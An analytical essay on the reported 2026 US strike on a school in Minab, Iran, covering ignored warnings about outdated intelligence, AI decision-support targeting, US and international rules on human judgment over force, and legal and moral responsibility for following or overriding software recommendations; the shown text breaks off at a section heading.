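CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders approved strikes despite receiving warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was years old. According to Common Dreams, the messages stated that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted." The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Two of CNN's three anonymous sources said that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency."

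Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets in the last stage before the war. Yuan (2026) writes in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, the Chinese state agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's report, that analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats, and did not update those of many lower-priority targets. Some of the records they did not update were a decade old.

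Checking the mobile targets first was sensible, but it didn't justify attacking the unchecked buildings the same day. A low-priority fixed site would still have been there a week later, so commanders could have left it off the first list until someone had checked it.

The workload does not seem prohibitive either. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a current image with an old file, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The task may have been several times larger, since planners prepare more targets than they hit on the first day and some images are hard to interpret, but the government had weeks to plan the campaign.

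A shortage of qualified people may have been a bigger problem than a shortage of time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, though he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. According to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the Pentagon program behind such teams had called for real-time maps of where civilians were. Such a map might have shown the school even if nobody found the 2019 note.

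If CNN's account is accurate, Minab resembles an override to strike. The resemblance is incomplete because the warning came from a database and concerned old records in general, not this building's use as a school. But a commander can order a new check without knowing what is wrong with a record. The strike therefore involved two separate failures. The people who decided on it did not learn that the building was a school, and they did not act on the general warning they received.

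### Whether AI played a part in the Minab strike

Early reports connected the strike with AI because Maven was in wide use that day. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not mean the school was one of them.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered intelligence and compiled the target lists. They say that the United States had probably selected the base as a target years earlier, and that AI is now used mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials have also said that an AI error is unlikely, although Just Security reports that investigators were examining the possibility. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with two in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed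 at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children.

The outdated record is the best-supported explanation for how the school became a target. But planners can still use Maven to rank a target from an old list or choose a weapon for it. Just Security raises the possibility that software imported the old label without checking it and made it appear better supported by analysis than it was. A reviewer might then have mistaken a ten-year-old entry for a recent finding. No public evidence shows that this happened at Minab, and only the planning software's records could confirm it or rule it out.

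Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even a simple internet search could have found the school. That depends on how a force uses the software. A program that compared target records with public maps might well have caught the error, but one that learned from the agency's own labels, or only ranked the sites on its list, would have repeated it. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

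### The death toll and the unpublished inquiry

Accounts differ on how many people were killed at Minab, and especially on how many were children. In a July letter, about two dozen senators cited press reports of at least 175 dead (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a lower figure, based on months of work to identify each victim.

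| Account | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168, of whom 157 are identified by name | 123 identified |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Most of the dead |
| Senators' letter | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The Airwars figures are the most dependable minimum, because Airwars lists a name for each death. The 34 adults on its list include 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. The Iranian figure for children alone equals the top of Airwars' range for everyone killed, so someone may have reported the total death toll as the number of children killed.

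The Pentagon announced an investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. Central Command has held them since. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, by early July, Central Command also had not ordered a standard review of all the intelligence on the strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

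The senators asked for the complete report by July 20. That month, President Trump said he did not think there could be "a conclusive report." Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, and no release was publicly known by early December 2026. Cohen reports that Central Command had meanwhile let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

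## Rules and procedures for human review

The main US policy on human judgment over weapons may not apply to software that only recommends targets. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." But it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems," which could include recommendation software because it cannot fire at the targets it proposes.

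### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. The right level also depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is and how the weapon might fail.

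The directive is more specific about design. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The data sources must be open to audit, and the armed forces must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. These rules do not specify how long a person must look at a target or what else they must consult.

Under the directive, a guided bomb counts as semi-autonomous if it can attack only targets that an operator has selected. An officer who approves a name from a software-generated list has presumably selected a target. If so, the directive covers the bomb but not how the officer chose that person.

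CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would extend the testing and design rules to targeting software. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous systems from review by senior officials, so software that waits for a human click might still avoid that review. The department's 2020 ethical principles already cover all its uses of AI, but their requirement of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is no more precise than the directive's wording.

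President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update it and requires annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but also for testing, controllable systems and accountable commanders. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

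A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the revision. Among other things, he asked how it would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, and which staff were responsible for limiting civilian harm from those systems.

### The 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill on June 10 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly specify what the phrase requires. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an attack. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would also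 prohibit applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment," according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

The records could matter most for decision support, since the US military has said it cannot tell which strikes relied on machine learning. Enforcing the testing rules would be harder, because the draft gives that job to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

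A House amendment addresses recommendations more directly, covering AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development (*Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Yet the House bill's requirements are weaker than the Senate's because it leaves more of the details to the Pentagon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the same magazine that the proposed rules mean such systems now need some governance too, citing their use in planning strikes on Iran (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). At a hearing on September 16, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

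On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the bill. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). It is unclear whether the committee's rules on human judgment remain in the bill. The procurement and research parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) have no section headings that mention human judgment, though such rules could appear in a later part.

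### British, NATO and UN positions

Britain and NATO use similar language but apply it to military AI in general, which should include decision support. According to The Cove, British policy from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight," and the surrounding framework refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. An officer who approved a name in 20 seconds could claim to have met any of these standards, because none defines a minimum review.

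A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2016. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the group. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but in July 2026 a Just Security article reported that the core goals remained unmet, partly because states disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether later sessions in 2026 brought agreement. Even if states agree on a treaty, it might not cover a system that leaves the decision to attack to a person.

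### Proposals to stop or restrict AI recommendations

Some organizations, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, want states to stop or restrict the use of AI to recommend targets. Others want tighter rules for its continued use. For example, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) proposed guardrails for the defense bill.

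The argument for ending the use of algorithmic target lists is that human review has not proved dependable. Software can produce names faster than anyone can check them, reviewers often cannot see why a name is on the list, and most people who override an algorithm choose the wrong cases. If review cannot fix the list, a force can protect civilians only by not using it.

The main objection to a ban is that people misidentify targets without software too. Human analysts mistook the Razzo family's homes in Mosul for Islamic State buildings, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade long before this kind of targeting software existed. The record that led to the Minab strike contained a human error that analysts failed to correct for years. A ban could replace one source of mistakes with another, and might remove a program that compares old records with current maps.

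Comparing error rates leaves out the number of strikes. Suppose analysts working without software propose 34 targets a day and 10 percent are wrong, while software helps the same staff propose 340 a day and only 5 percent are wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of mistaken targets rises from about 3 a day to 17. Supporters can reply that the extra strikes may save soldiers' lives or shorten the war, but they would have to show this for the targets further down the list, which usually have less military value.

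A ban would also be hard to verify. Israel denies that it uses AI to identify militants, and outsiders cannot inspect the software. A state might comply while its enemy did not.

A narrower restriction fits the evidence better than a complete ban. The case for a ban is strongest for software that picks out people by ordinary habits, such as changing phones or moving house. Its lists are likely to include many civilians wherever fighters are rare, and a reviewer with the same records can seldom identify them. When software marks a missile launcher in a video, the reviewer can look at the footage and check it against other sensors. A force could reasonably keep using software to find such objects if it tests the software in local conditions and reviews its proposals properly.

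### What effective review would cost

The following procedures could help reviewers find mistakes and act on them. The table estimates the time they would take for 340 proposed targets a day, the average number struck each day in the first weeks of the Iran campaign. The times per target are invented.

| Procedure | Staff time per day | Real targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 minutes of review per target | 113 hours, or about 14 people on eight-hour shifts | Mobile targets that leave within 20 minutes |
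| An hour of surveillance from a separate source | 340 hours, plus the aircraft | 14 or 15 in 100, using the earlier example of a delayed strike |
| Human judgment before the software's answer | 57 hours, at five minutes each for 340 proposals and 340 other cases | Few, if reviewers still know where to look |
| One planted false target per 20 proposals | 6 hours | None directly, but reviewers may become more cautious |
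| Written reasons for every decision | 11 hours, at two minutes each | Almost none |
| Pauses on 5 percent of targets for an hour of checks | 17 hours | Any of the 17 that leave |
| Suspension after grave civilian harm | 167 hours in total to recheck 1,000 records | Fleeting targets in the suspended category |

A minimum review time would rule out the 20-second approvals that officers described in Gaza. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 reviewers could finish in 23 working days. That delay is reasonable for men who return to the same home every night, but a launcher about to fire would need an exception.

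The evidence that time alone improves decisions is weak. The aircraft experiments could not isolate the effect of haste, and analysts misjudged the Razzo homes despite having 95 minutes of video. A reviewer with nothing further to examine may just wait for the time to pass.

More evidence supports giving reviewers information that the software did not use. The bail judges who beat the algorithm made better use of such information, and a source independent of the phone records can reveal errors in them. The source also has to address the right question. Hearing a voice on the phone may establish that the person is a man, but not that he is a fighter.

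In the earlier example, a force that delayed its strike for an hour of surveillance would spare 82 of every 100 civilians on the list but lose 14 or 15 of every 100 fighters on it, compared with striking everyone at once.

A shortage of surveillance aircraft may limit this procedure more than a shortage of staff. A force that can spare 100 hours of drone time a day can check 100 targets, so a strict rule would cap the number of strikes. Commanders may be tempted to relax the rule when a war speeds up, as the Israeli army reportedly did at the start of the Gaza war.

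Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the software's does not prevent them from deferring to it. Participants in the simulated drone missions recorded their answers first and still reversed them in more than half of the cases where the software disagreed. However, recording the first answer allows a force to see who changed their mind and send those cases to a second person.

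This procedure works only if the reviewer does not already know the software's answer. If every file comes from the target list, reviewers will know that the software flagged it, so the force has to mix in files that the software did not flag. With video, hiding the yellow box could cause people to miss the vehicle, as they reportedly did at Barisha. The screen could instead mark the vehicle's location and hide the label.

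Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and record how many the screeners find. A military force could similarly mix files on people or buildings it knows to be civilian into the algorithm's real recommendations and record how many the reviewers reject. This would give reviewers feedback they normally lack, though there is no public evidence of how well it works in targeting.

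If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted files, their true detection rate would probably be between 67 and 89 percent. With 17 planted files a day, a team would reach 50 in three days, but each of its 14 members would need about six weeks to review that many. The force should also plant known military targets, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Planted files with deliberate errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to imitate. A reviewer who catches an obviously wrong address may still miss a ten-year-old photograph, so past mistakes are a better model for these files than obvious errors. The force also needs a reliable way to remove every planted file before it can lead to a strike.

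If reviewers must explain only their refusals, approving a recommendation becomes the easier choice, and the behavior of bail judges before elections suggests that such incentives matter. Requiring reasons for approvals too would reduce this imbalance and give investigators a record of what the reviewer knew.

If a form has a box for reasons, reviewers could soon fill it with a stock phrase, and people sometimes invent reasons after they have accepted advice. Specific entries are harder to fake. A form could require the date of the newest image, an independent source that supports the identification, and the civilian explanation the reviewer ruled out. At Minab, an entry for the image date might have exposed the old record, but only if someone had refused to approve a target with an old date.

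**Authority to pause.** A reviewer who finds a problem needs to be able to stop the process without harming their career. The law already requires attackers to suspend some attacks, but a junior officer may not want to delay a general's plan. The Patriot crew had trained to engage early, which made waiting harder. No experiments have tested whether protecting reviewers from punishment would produce better pauses or just more of them, so a force would have to check the results with planted files.

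A workable rule would end a pause only when a named senior officer records a reason for overruling it, never because time runs out. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings before Minab would have had to explain in writing why each strike based on an old record could not wait. Delaying a strike on a building by a day usually loses nothing, but when the target is a launcher, the senior officer has to be available within minutes or the pause will in effect cancel the strike.

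After grave civilian harm, a force could suspend the system or database involved until it knows whether other targets have the same fault. Air forces ground aircraft after some crashes for the same reason. The suspension should start before anyone has established blame, because an investigation's findings can take months to reach other officers, as they did after Minab.

Suspending all of Maven would greatly slow targeting if a cell of about 20 people now does work that once took 2,000. But a suspension can be limited to certain targets. After Minab, commanders could have halted strikes on fixed sites with old records until staff had rechecked the records, and still attacked launchers that crews could see. NSPM-11 bars companies from having the power to disable a military AI system, so the government must hold the authority to suspend one.

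## Legal responsibility for following or overriding a recommendation

A force that suspends a faulty system must still determine who is legally responsible for the people already killed. An officer who overrides the system by refusing a recommended strike rarely breaks the law of war, but one who overrides its warning and attacks may commit a war crime.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of war does not require anyone to attack, but it sometimes requires attackers to stop. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, they must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to verify applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack," a phrase that the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) cites as one of the few places where the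 treaty implies a human decision-maker. The duty to cancel has no such wording, and lawyers generally apply it to the people carrying out the attack as well. A reviewer who sees children entering a building must therefore stop the strike, or alert someone who can, even if a general has approved it.

"Apparent" means more than doubtful, so a reviewer who is merely unsure has no duty under this rule to cancel the attack. The attack may still be unlawful because of the presumption of civilian status or because nobody made a check that was feasible.

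A soldier who refuses a recommended strike may also be disobeying a lawful order, which armed forces punish. Some national laws go further. Article 99 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime, in the presence of the enemy, to willfully fail to do one's utmost to destroy enemy forces that it is one's duty to destroy, or to fail to give practicable help to friendly troops in battle. An analyst in a distant headquarters may not be in the enemy's presence, but could still be charged with disobedience.

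A soldier has no duty to obey an order to kill people known to be civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, accepts superior orders as a defense only under narrow conditions, including that the order was not manifestly unlawful. A software recommendation is not an order, so an operator cannot use this defense just because the software proposed the target.

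### The freedom to hold back

The legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks the freedom to refuse matters even when the target is certainly lawful. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell could have shot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. He did not shoot, partly because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist."

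Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the law relies on people sometimes choosing not to carry out lawful attacks, which keeps wars from reaching the full violence the rules allow. An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target would remove this restraint, even if it never made a mistake. It would also take away the target's hope that someone might spare him. The reason for sparing him need not be compassion, since their argument rests on a person's ability to choose otherwise.

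However, mercy can lead to other people's deaths. Orwell thought the runner was probably carrying a message to an officer, and it might have led to an attack on Orwell's own unit. If a reviewer spares a rocket crew that then fires on a town, the residents suffer for a decision they had no part in. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations can outweigh their argument, especially if autonomous weapons would greatly reduce suffering. Their argument therefore supports keeping someone in a position to refuse, but it does not show that any particular refusal is right. It also fits commanders better than junior reviewers, because an army can lawfully order a subordinate to make an attack that international law permits but does not require.

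Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their objection directly to decision-support systems, because a person who defers to software has still chosen to do so. For them, the formal ability to refuse is enough, and they note that courts hold soldiers responsible for acts committed under heavy social pressure. But George Orwell spared an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because he saw the man holding up his trousers as he ran. A reviewer who gets a name, a score and 20 seconds sees nothing that could prompt mercy. Their concern about using force to the legal limit also applies to software designed to list every lawful target, and they acknowledge in a footnote that such software could greatly increase the suffering in a war.

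### Intent and knowledge

Suppose two officers, Reed and Cole, each order a strike on a van, and each strike kills a family. Reed's software estimated a 96 percent chance that her target was carrying fighters and recommended the attack. Cole's software estimated a 10 percent chance for his target and warned that the passengers were probably civilians, but he attacked anyway.

At the ICC, the obvious charge would be the war crime of intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events." They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) notes that ICC judges have interpreted this standard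 of knowledge as requiring near certainty.

Reed thought she was attacking fighters, so she did not commit this crime. Cole's guilt depends on what he believed. He intended to attack civilians if he accepted the warning and wanted to hit the van regardless, but not if he honestly thought the software was wrong. He might also have thought that the passengers were probably civilians but hoped they were fighters, and it is unclear whether a 90 percent probability would count as knowledge.

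One proposal would treat *willful blindness* as knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they realize that a fact is very probably true but avoid confirming it so that they can deny knowing it. Coco knew of no ICC decision that had adopted the proposal, and added that even a willfully blind officer might lack the intent to attack civilians.

A charge of causing excessive civilian harm would not be much easier to prove. The court's rules require the attacker to have personally judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who relied on the software's estimate without considering the question has not made that judgment.

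### Mistakes of fact and logged warnings

Article 32 of the Rome Statute excludes responsibility when a mistake of fact means that the accused lacked the required mental state. Coco explains that the mistake must be genuine but does not have to be reasonable. Mistaking a civilian for a fighter qualifies, but mistaking one civilian for another does not, because the attacker still meant to hit a civilian.

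A logged warning matters because the unreasonableness of a claimed belief can be evidence that the accused never held it. A log could show the warning's text, how long it stayed on Cole's screen and whether he opened the file behind it. This would make it hard for him to claim that he did not know the passengers might be civilians.

But the log can't show what he thought of the warning. If the software issues 200 warnings a day and 190 are false, an officer who dismisses one may sincerely think it is another false alarm. If it issues two a month and is nearly always right, that explanation is much less believable. A court would therefore need the system's record of past warnings as well as the log of this one. Logs can also protect operators. Reed's might show that she received no warning and made every check available to her.

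The warnings before the strike on the school in Minab reportedly concerned old intelligence in general. They are weak evidence that commanders knew the building was a school, but stronger evidence that commanders knew some of their records might be wrong. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

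Bo thought it would be hard to argue that those responsible neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. She wrote in March, before CNN reported the warnings. The warnings strengthen the case that those responsible consciously accepted the risk. The evidence for intent is much weaker, since the target database still listed the school as part of a naval base. The ICC is unlikely to decide the matter, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute.

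### The dispute over recklessness

The recklessness standard best separates Reed from Cole. A reckless person foresees a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead. According to the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, recklessness is enough for the war crime of willfully attacking civilians, and the Yugoslavia tribunal followed that approach in *Galić*. The Rome Statute does not adopt recklessness as a general standard.

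*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds that several international courts have accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state for war crimes, though not consistently. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) questions whether the tribunals' decisions show that customary law includes this standard, and disputes how much authority tribunals have to shape custom. The disagreement mattered after the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The military disciplined 16 people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, while critics argued that recklessness could have been enough.

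Cole saw a specific warning and took the risk, so a court applying this standard could probably convict him unless he had good evidence against the warning. Reed is harder to convict the more she trusted the software, because someone who never considers that a recommendation could be wrong has not consciously accepted a risk. Similarly, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication* notice, Bo found that even standards based on accepting a risk would often not be met for people working with partly autonomous systems.

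Reed's screen showed the software's estimate of a 4 percent chance of error, so in one sense she accepted the possibility of killing civilians. So does everyone who approves a strike at less than full certainty. A workable test therefore has to depend on whether the risk was justified, which reopens the legal and moral disputes about how much doubt an attacker may accept.

Negligence would cover more cases, because it includes people who should have noticed a risk but did not. International law generally does not treat a negligent attack as a war crime, but national law can punish one. Coco suggests that states consider a negligence offense, with lighter sentences, for people who use automated or autonomous weapons. The present rules favor anyone who avoided learning enough to have doubts, but this offense could apply to a reviewer who approved names without reading the files.

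### When reliance is reasonable

Reed's mistake could excuse her at the ICC if it was honest, even though it was unreasonable. Reasonableness still matters for negligence under national law, for military discipline and for whether the force took all feasible precautions. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* discusses an international declaration that calls for "appropriate care." The paper suggests this means making a conscious decision about the particular case, informed by what the system does, the user's training on it and knowledge of the target.

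Shany and Shereshevsky describe software that gives a commander the exact location of a weapons cache in an apartment building and rates the absence of civilians there as certain. Relying on this output would be reasonable if the force had tested the software's count of occupants in similar buildings, the information was current and nothing contradicted it. It would be unreasonable if the software had counted people only by their phone signals and the commander knew that the residents had no electricity to charge their phones.

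An operator may reasonably rely on a software recommendation even if it was unreasonable for the force to rely on the software. Suppose an operator's superiors told her that the software was well tested, but knew that it had been tested in a desert and she was working in a city. She may have had no reason to doubt them, but those who withheld this information are still responsible for failing to take precautions.

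### Commanders

Commanders are directly responsible for crimes they order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, they can also be responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is closer to negligence than to intent. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) explains that this rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If an operator made an honest mistake and committed no crime, her commander cannot be guilty under this rule, even if he should have known that the software was unreliable.

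Most lawyers reject the idea that software could be the subordinate in a command responsibility case, because it cannot form criminal intent. Some have proposed treating command responsibility as a separate offense of neglecting a duty, which might not require a guilty subordinate, but courts have not adopted that approach. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges adapt command responsibility and the rules on assisting crimes to cover decision-support systems, rather than impose strict liability, under which a person could be guilty without fault.

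If Cole's strike was a crime, his commander is at greater legal risk. A log showing that the unit dismissed 50 warnings last month could help prove that the commander should have known what was happening. A developer who knowingly assisted the crime might also be liable, though the ICC's rule on assistance appears to require that the developer meant to facilitate the crime. Other tribunals have accepted knowledge as sufficient.

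Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes a "responsibility gap" that can arise when a human relies on an algorithm, because there may be no one with the required mental state. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that honest human mistakes already go unpunished, and that the gap matters only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes this comparison.

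Heller is right about a single case, since Reed would be no guiltier if a human analyst had misled her. But investigators could question the analyst and might find that he or she had lied or ignored evidence. A software fault can also lead operators to make the same honest mistake in hundreds of strikes, and each operator may be able to say truthfully that nothing seemed wrong.

### States

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The conduct of its armed forces counts as the state's own, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Intent is usually irrelevant unless the rule the state broke requires it.

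There is a dispute about whether the rule of distinction bans only intentional attacks on civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken positions that treat it this way. On that view, Reed's state broke no rule if her mistake was honest and reasonable and the force had made every feasible check. If the force skipped a feasible check, it breached its duty to take precautions, and the state owes reparation. Cole's state would probably be responsible too, unless he had good evidence that the warning was wrong.

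Victims have few courts in which to enforce this legal responsibility. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and the two governments settled in 1996 without the US admitting legal responsibility.

Hathaway and Khan examined US military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that mistakes often came from recurring faults. In the article's section on reform, which Khan did not work on, Hathaway argues that punishing more individuals will not reduce such mistakes, and she favors more emphasis on a state's legal duty to correct the systems that cause them. Her approach suits decision-support software because correcting a threshold or a database can prevent mistakes that no single reviewer could have recognized.

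### Why following the software may feel safer

An operator who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the software, the tests and the superiors who approved it, while one who overrides a correct recommendation has only personal judgment as a defense. For example, if an operator rejects a recommended strike on a man who later kills soldiers, the log will contain the recommendation and the operator's name.

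International criminal law creates only part of this incentive, by rightly making officers cautious about attacking despite a warning. The pressure to accept a recommended strike comes mainly from orders, career concerns and colleagues. Coco adds that soldiers in a strict hierarchy may be reluctant to override expensive equipment, and that relying on a machine can make a decision feel more legitimate.

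Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center in 1983 when its computers reported incoming US missiles. He correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. He later recalled that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

Holding people accountable for their decisions may reduce automation bias. Coco cites early studies in which it did, though other researchers dispute the effect. Accountability, like a rule requiring written reasons, would have to cover approvals as well as refusals.

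### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a human who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there thought a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light going out showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

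The wrong person can take the blame for a strike, as Elish expects, even if nobody is criminally responsible for it, which is the responsibility gap that worries Jain. For example, a criminal court may be unable to convict Reed, but her own force may still discipline her because she clicked "approve" and her name is in the log.

One reply to Elish is that a force can assign responsibility to the people who had more control. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, proposes that legal, technical and operational authorities sign recurring reviews of each system. The review records would link every stage, from data collection to use in the field, to identifiable people or teams. Investigators could then find out who set the threshold, who approved the training data, who decided that the software was ready for use in a city, and who chose old maps as input or turned off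 a warning about the age of the data. If the reviewer could not have detected the fault, these people should have to explain it.

Identifying the officer who set a confidence threshold does not establish that the officer committed a crime. The war crime of attacking civilians requires that civilians be the intended object of the attack, and the officer means each strike to hit a fighter. An officer who sets a threshold of 0.95 for a thousand strikes can be almost certain that some civilians will die by mistake, and Article 30 of the Rome Statute counts awareness of a nearly certain result as a form of intent. But any commander in a long war can also predict some mistaken killings, so this kind of foresight can't be enough for guilt. No international court appears to have decided such a case.

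The case against the officer is much stronger if the officer approved the system after tests showed it was 60 percent accurate. Even if the approval was not a war crime, the military can dismiss the officer or withdraw the officer's authority to approve systems, and neither step requires proof that the officer intended to kill civilians.

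## Whether an override leaves the operator with dirty hands

An officer whom no court could convict may still have wronged the people a strike killed. Philosophers say someone has *dirty hands* if they wrong somebody in doing what is right overall. An override can leave an operator with dirty hands, but less often than talk of tragic choices in war suggests.

### Walzer's argument

The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the idea of dirty hands its modern form in *Political Action* (1973). He imagines a politician who takes office during a colonial war that he has promised to end. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colonial capital. The bombs will explode within 24 hours, and the government holds a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician orders his officers to torture the man to save the residents, although he believes that torture is always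 wrong and often said so during his campaign.

Walzer thinks a politician's order to torture a prisoner can be right on balance and still leave the politician guilty of a moral crime. Whatever the prisoner has done, he does not deserve torture, so the order wrongs him, and the politician should feel guilty, not just sad. Walzer contrasts the politician with Saint Augustine's melancholy soldier, who finds killing in a just war terrible but does not think it wrong. An operator who correctly identifies an enemy fighter and kills him within the rules is in the soldier's position. Even if the killing weighs heavily on the operator, he does not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense.

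One reply is that moral rules only summarize what has usually worked, so someone who breaks a rule for good reason has nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer answers that people defending themselves offer excuses as well as justifications, as if the rule still applied to them. Another reply is that guilt is merely useful, because it stops people from breaking good rules too readily. But someone who believes this has no reason to feel guilty, so the feeling will tend to disappear.

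Walzer's later work on war is much stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he came to think that leaders may deliberately kill innocent people only when the survival of their whole community is at stake. Hardly any decision about a single target comes close to meeting that condition.

### The wrong that remains

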